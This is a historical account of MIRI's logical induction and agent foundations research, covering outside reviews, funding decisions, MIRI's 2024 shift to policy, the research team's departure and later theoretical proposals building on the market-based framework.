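The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, which makes large grants for work on AI risk. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work hard to judge and recruited twelve reviewers. Four were its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The others were seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

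The reviewers assessed four earlier pieces of work, including the two half-solutions to logical uncertainty. MIRI had also submitted logical induction, but it had not yet written up the result and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, saw a presentation of it, so the published verdict is mainly about the earlier work.

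The reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, although one praised a paper on software for checking proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

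Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 despite these reservations. It was unsure of its own judgement, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem.

### Soares's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed with many of the criticisms. He found neither half-solution very compelling alone, but the two together had led to logical induction. Before the reviews, he had given "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of being rated good by an external reviewer, and the paper on unbounded delays an 8% chance.

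MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about its progress, but outsiders also had no easy way to confirm MIRI's more favourable view of its work.

One adviser objected to the focus on what happens in the limit, and wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably with the computing time it has. A system that misses some patterns may be perfectly safe if it is suitably uncertain about them, while a system guaranteed to correct itself eventually may still be certain of something false today. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrected a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate the value of situations. The comment was about "Inductive Coherence", but it applies equally to logical induction, most of whose guarantees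 also concern the limit.

Soares thought double Q-learning was a good kind of research, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help. This expectation explains MIRI's choice of topic but does not answer the objection. He suspected that he and the advisers really disagreed about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. Soares was more pessimistic than the advisers about the first question and more hopeful about the second.

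### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey explained his doubts about "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to understand the case for it. As he summarized that case, designers without a satisfying theory of reasoning will probably make mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic once people can no longer intervene.

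Dewey agreed that existing theories were inadequate and that it would be worrying to build advanced AI without some reason to think it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's theories would provide one. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest examples were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealised agent based on it, and neither seemed to have been applicable in practice. He also noted that few AI researchers, even among those who cared about alignment, were enthusiastic about MIRI's approach. He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming they did little other alignment research.

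He then considered an alternative, based largely on Christiano's ideas, of training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would need only a vague model of human judgement to know that people would not approve of killing the user. If this worked, MIRI's theory would add little. Dewey therefore lowered his estimate to about 10%.

Soares replied that basic theory from Bayes, Turing and Shannon had proved useful, and that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He compared the design mistakes he feared to a choice made in the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice still causes security flaws. The example shows that a small early choice can do lasting harm, but not that a theory of logical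 uncertainty would help designers avoid such a choice.

Dewey thought a 10% chance was high enough to justify funding. Other funders were likely to neglect this work, and he gave weight to the fact that thoughtful people at MIRI were much more optimistic than he was. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the approach and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The 2017 grant

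Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which was two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

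On balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but the review had strengthened the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy published neither the reviewer's name nor the review, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the praise was for the mathematics and how much for its likely use in AI safety. The grant, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on other work, including the new research programme it began that year.

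## MIRI's change of course and later judgments, 2018–2026

Agent foundations had been MIRI's main research effort since 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to its new research directions, an engineering-heavy alignment programme that it kept mostly unpublished. A 2018 statement, quoted in MIRI (2020), listed three strands: looking for entirely new low-level foundations for optimisation, trying to understand parts of thinking that could be very transparent, and experimenting with some specific alignment problems.

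Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, was most excited about finding a practical basis for AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent. Modern machine learning uses gradient descent to adjust a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Logical induction came before this programme and was not part of it.

### What "largely failed" referred to

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and both men thought advanced AI might arrive before it could pay off. Soares still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue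 the project.

His verdict applied only to the programme begun in 2017, which MIRI scaled back while continuing to work on agent foundations. MIRI named two pieces of theory, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of 2020. In Cartesian frames, Garrabrant let the boundary between an agent and its environment depend on how one divides up a physical situation, whereas theorists usually treat the two as separate things joined by fixed inputs and outputs. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world. MIRI thought it might apply to many problems, including how to combine probability with logical deduction, which is the problem logical induction addresses.

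Demski, who had joined MIRI by then, was still developing the ideas behind logical induction. In 2018 he had called it major progress and a generalisation of the Bayesian account of belief that does not require logical omniscience. His 2020 essay "Radical Probabilism" takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that people can rationally change their beliefs without becoming certain of anything new. A logical inductor does this whenever its prices move on a day with no new theorems. Demski granted that the essay could be read as merely explaining the older result, but he thought it pointed to an important change of perspective. Others wrote introductions to logical induction, including Mark Xu in 2021 and Alex Flint, whose 2022 introduction was for software engineers.

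### The 2024 strategy

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would now prioritize policy and communications. MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It wrote that there had been little progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field was working on questions that missed the core difficulties or assumed them away.

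This judgement is about how far the field still had to go, and it is compatible with thinking that logical induction was a real advance. A MIRI employee had earlier described Soares and Yudkowsky as holding much the same view. The employee said the research was producing results, but too slowly for them to expect it to determine whether humanity survived.

Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive therefore mattered a lot. Some of MIRI's staff were more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should not attempt alignment at all at their current level of ability. They wanted humanity to enhance its own intelligence first,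 for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. In a dissenting note to the announcement, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as developing safety standards, and thought MIRI's experience in agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks for that work.

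One reader objected to the pessimism itself. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared this to physics in the late 1800s, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, before Einstein's special relativity arrived quite suddenly. The comparison is a good reason not to treat slow progress as proof that a problem is hopeless. But it is no reason to expect a breakthrough within nine years rather than fifty, and MIRI's case for changing course depended on that difference.

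### The agent foundations team leaves

In January MIRI still intended to continue its alignment research and expand the research team. In June it announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more doubtful that such research would produce important results in time.

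MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with its own restricted funds. They decided on a full separation, while praising the team for "some stellar work" and a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* described the research programme as "recently discontinued".

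A reader of the June announcement thought the decision conflicted with MIRI's new policy. MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and the reader argued that it should keep sponsoring research that would use the extra time to work on problems somebody will eventually have to solve. In the discussion under the newsletter from MIRI (2024), Rob Bensinger, a member of its staff, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. He wrote that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, although he personally thought the world was better off with the work than without it.

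Bensinger's answer suggests that short timelines were only part of the explanation. If lack of time had been the only problem, agent foundations would have been a natural project for the period after a halt. MIRI's leaders also seem to have ranked this work below other uses of their money and attention, but they published no assessment of particular results explaining why.

Several readers thought the researchers might do better elsewhere, where they could set their own agenda and raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. But a new organization, AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), applied for funding on behalf of several former members of the team and received relatively little.

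### Demski's account and Garrabrant's history

In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, a blunter description than MIRI's own. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision, and then on grant and job applications. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he mainly planned to do so.

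Demski called his main programme "tiling agents", which concerns when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. The agent need not copy itself exactly, and might change almost everything except the safety-relevant parts. The hard part is Vingean reflection, since the agent has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself. Demski also hoped to learn when people can justifiably trust AI systems, which is a similar problem. Self-trust was one of the properties proved of logical inductors in 2016, so he was continuing, without MIRI's support, a line of research to which that result had contributed.

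Demski was also tired of secrecy. He wrote that there was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what would happen. He thought secret research moved significantly more slowly because it lacked the feedback public work gets, though he noted that some at MIRI disagreed.

Logical induction is slight evidence for his side. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes years of fairly open work. Garrabrant first compared notes with Demski in 2013, after they met at a local meet-up for readers of the website LessWrong, and they started a research group in 2014. They gave up on Garrabrant's first proposal because certain observations could sharply lower a sentence's probability when they should not have. Garrabrant later wrote public blog posts to stay motivated, and presented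 a cleaner algorithm for learning frequencies at a Berkeley seminar in November 2015.

The main idea came to him while he was walking to work in February 2016. A reasoner loses money to one type of gambler if it fails to learn frequencies and to another if its beliefs don't become coherent, so a single rule against losing unlimited amounts to any gambler would prevent both failures. He told everyone at the office. Taylor pointed out that they could use continuity, and the same day the two of them showed that a suitable market exists. MIRI's researchers spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time they weren't sure they wanted to publish it.

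This history also supports Soares's defence of the half-solutions that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found unimpressive, since Garrabrant built on both.

### The 2025 dispute over agent foundations

The researchers who carried on still had to explain what would count as success, and Alex Altair of the research group Dovetail tried to do so in August 2025. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it studies a real phenomenon, agents, with methods that are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. Altair could hardly think of an experiment that would be relevant to his current work. His model for the field was the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and others worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

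An anonymous commenter, who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety, replied that researchers need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. The commenter argued that people remember the pure mathematics that later became useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. In the commenter's view, test cases are available, since humans are partly agent-like and current AI models are easy to experiment on. A theory that has produced no results about either, the commenter wrote, is unlikely to work for the first very powerful systems, which may be just as messy. The commenter also doubted the comparison with computation, because computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Even there, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time is of little practical use if the constants are enormous.

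Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field to string theory. Showell argued that the field studies idealised superintelligent systems that nobody can test and has persistently failed to connect them to real systems.

A commenter called aysja answered that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many of science's basic concepts, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, so a low success rate is as much an objection to experiments as to theory. The anonymous critic replied that the successful theories in physics survived because people then tested them.

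Altair accepted that his theory would eventually have to be tested against reality. He had used "experiments" to mean things like training neural networks, and he said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions were realistic. He did not yet have a theory to test after a little over three years of work, and he would not be surprised to need a few more. He also rejected Showell's description of the field, because most of the work he knew of, including Garrabrant's and Demski's, did not rely on reasoning about idealised superintelligence.

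When Showell asked for a testable prediction about current systems, Cole Wyeth said he had predicted that large language models would approximate Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction reasonably well without extra training. Later experiments appeared to support this, though Wyeth called the connection very loose. The prediction also concerns Solomonoff induction, so it offers little support for the usefulness of logical induction. Nobody in this exchange had connected logical induction's guarantees to the behaviour of an existing AI system.

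Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, gave a much warmer verdict during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. Asked in effect why donors should choose MIRI over other organisations, he wrote that the agent foundations team felt to him like "a slam dunk at the time". He said it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Like the others, he was speaking for himself. He labelled this an employee's opinion and said he could not speak for Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon. His view is compatible with much of the criticism, because ideas can shape how people discuss agency without making any AI system safer.

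A different defence appeared in the comments on Richard Ngo's (2026) *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research. One participant criticised MIRI for having once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Another replied that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve agent foundations. On this view, starting with theory was valuable partly because MIRI would not go on to build the AI if the theory failed. This argument supports MIRI's caution regardless of the value of its theorems.

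### New versions of the market

In *Market Logic I*, Demski (2025) still considers the 2016 result "a somewhat plausible sketch" of reasoning with limited computing power. But he argues that it gives no independent reason to use classical logic or ordinary probability, because its inventors built classical logic into the rules.

A share of φ and a share of "not φ" are together worth a dollar, because classical logic guarantees that exactly one of them will pay out. An early draft of the 2016 paper let traders exchange such a pair for a dollar directly. The published version gets the same effect by letting them bet on logical combinations of sentences, in worlds that obey the usual truth tables. In both versions, the sum of the two prices must converge to 1. The theorems still hold, but because both versions assume classical logic, the theorems' agreement with probability theory is weaker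 evidence that probability theory is the right standard.

Sam Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version of logical induction that uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. There, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1. Conditioning on the assumption that one of the two must hold restores ordinary probabilities.

Demski wanted to see which logic would emerge if nobody chose one in advance. In his market, traders can buy and sell any goods priced between $0 and $1. The market doesn't need a separate list of theorems, because revealing that a sentence is true amounts to fixing its price, and a sufficiently rich trader could do that from within the market.

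Logical relationships then correspond to exchanges that can never lose money. A ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow is always worth at least as much as one that pays only if it rains after a cloudy morning, so anyone holding the second should be willing to swap it for the first. This matches the way "rain after a cloudy morning" implies "rain". Betting against a good works like negation. The trader must set aside a dollar as security, so if the good costs 30 cents, the whole position is worth 70 cents. Similarly, in Łukasiewicz logic, where statements can be partly true, "not φ" is true to degree 0.7 if φ is true to degree 0.3. Demski wrote this up quickly and left some definitions incomplete, so it is only a sketch of a successor.

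As an alternative, other researchers have proposed using options for questions that no finite amount of checking can settle, or equivalently, bets on a game in which one player tries to verify the claim and the other tries to refute it. Real prediction markets handle such questions awkwardly, because the price on an open mathematical conjecture often reflects whether people expect someone to prove it rather than whether they think it is true.

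The ideas have also influenced work on AIXI, the idealised agent that Dewey had cited as a theory without practical use. AIXI treats the agent as separate from its environment. In a recent extension, agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they must be uncertain about themselves. This lets them reason about other agents running similar algorithms and cooperate in ways that standard AIXI agents cannot. A researcher who had been in contact with the extension's developers believed that Demski and Garrabrant were their main inspiration. The researcher placed part of the method about halfway between logical induction and an older approach to agents that reason about each other.

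### A criterion that may ask too much

In 2026 a participant whom Ngo mentored in MATS, a programme that pairs alignment researchers with mentors, began a LessWrong sequence proposing two ways to build on logical induction. The participant admires the theory but thinks its criterion is far too strong and its algorithm unusable.

The first proposal is a theory of action. Game theorists normally start by listing each player's possible actions and how much the player values each outcome. The participant hopes to derive both the actions and the values from beliefs. In one example, a predictor is connected to a robot arm that moves whenever the predictor becomes confident that the arm will move. An accurate predictor would learn that some of its beliefs come true because it holds them. Those beliefs can be called actions, and the predictor's goals are then the outcomes it considers likely that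 depend on those actions.

This definition draws on logical inductors' ability to form accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, but it also covers things that nobody would ordinarily call actions. And if choosing just means being uncertain what one will do, a logical inductor gradually stops choosing, because its beliefs converge in the limit.

The second proposal concerns preferences. In the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader can keep an agent taking $5 instead of $10 forever. Garrabrant treated this as a failure, but the participant suggests that the agent can be understood as strongly preferring the $5, and that listing the traders in a different order would give it different preferences. A reviewer worried that this counts only the preferences an agent reveals in its behaviour. The interpretation also doesn't help someone who built the agent to earn money, because the agent still takes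 the $5.

The participant's complaint about the criterion starts with the binary digits of π. They look random, so a sensible reasoner might give each one a 50% chance of being a 1 until there is a reason to calculate it. A logical inductor cannot do this, because some efficient traders calculate the digits. Having to calculate one such sequence isn't excessive, but the inductor has to keep up with every sequence that any efficient trader can calculate.

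For the same reason, the inductor cannot save effort by permanently ignoring unpromising traders. The algorithm gives very little weight to traders late in the list, but it must eventually run them all, because any trader it left out might exploit the market. This is awkward for the second proposal, which links an agent's preferences to its choices about what not to think about.

An unattainable ideal can still be useful if people know how to approximate it and how large the error will be. Garrabrant and his co-authors had hoped in 2016 that practical methods would follow, but ten years later the participant knew of no good approximation. One idea was to protect the market only against traders with short descriptions, and to list the simplest first. The reasoner might then learn patterns with compact explanations without having to match every calculation an efficient program can do. The participant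 had not yet found a version that seemed principled.
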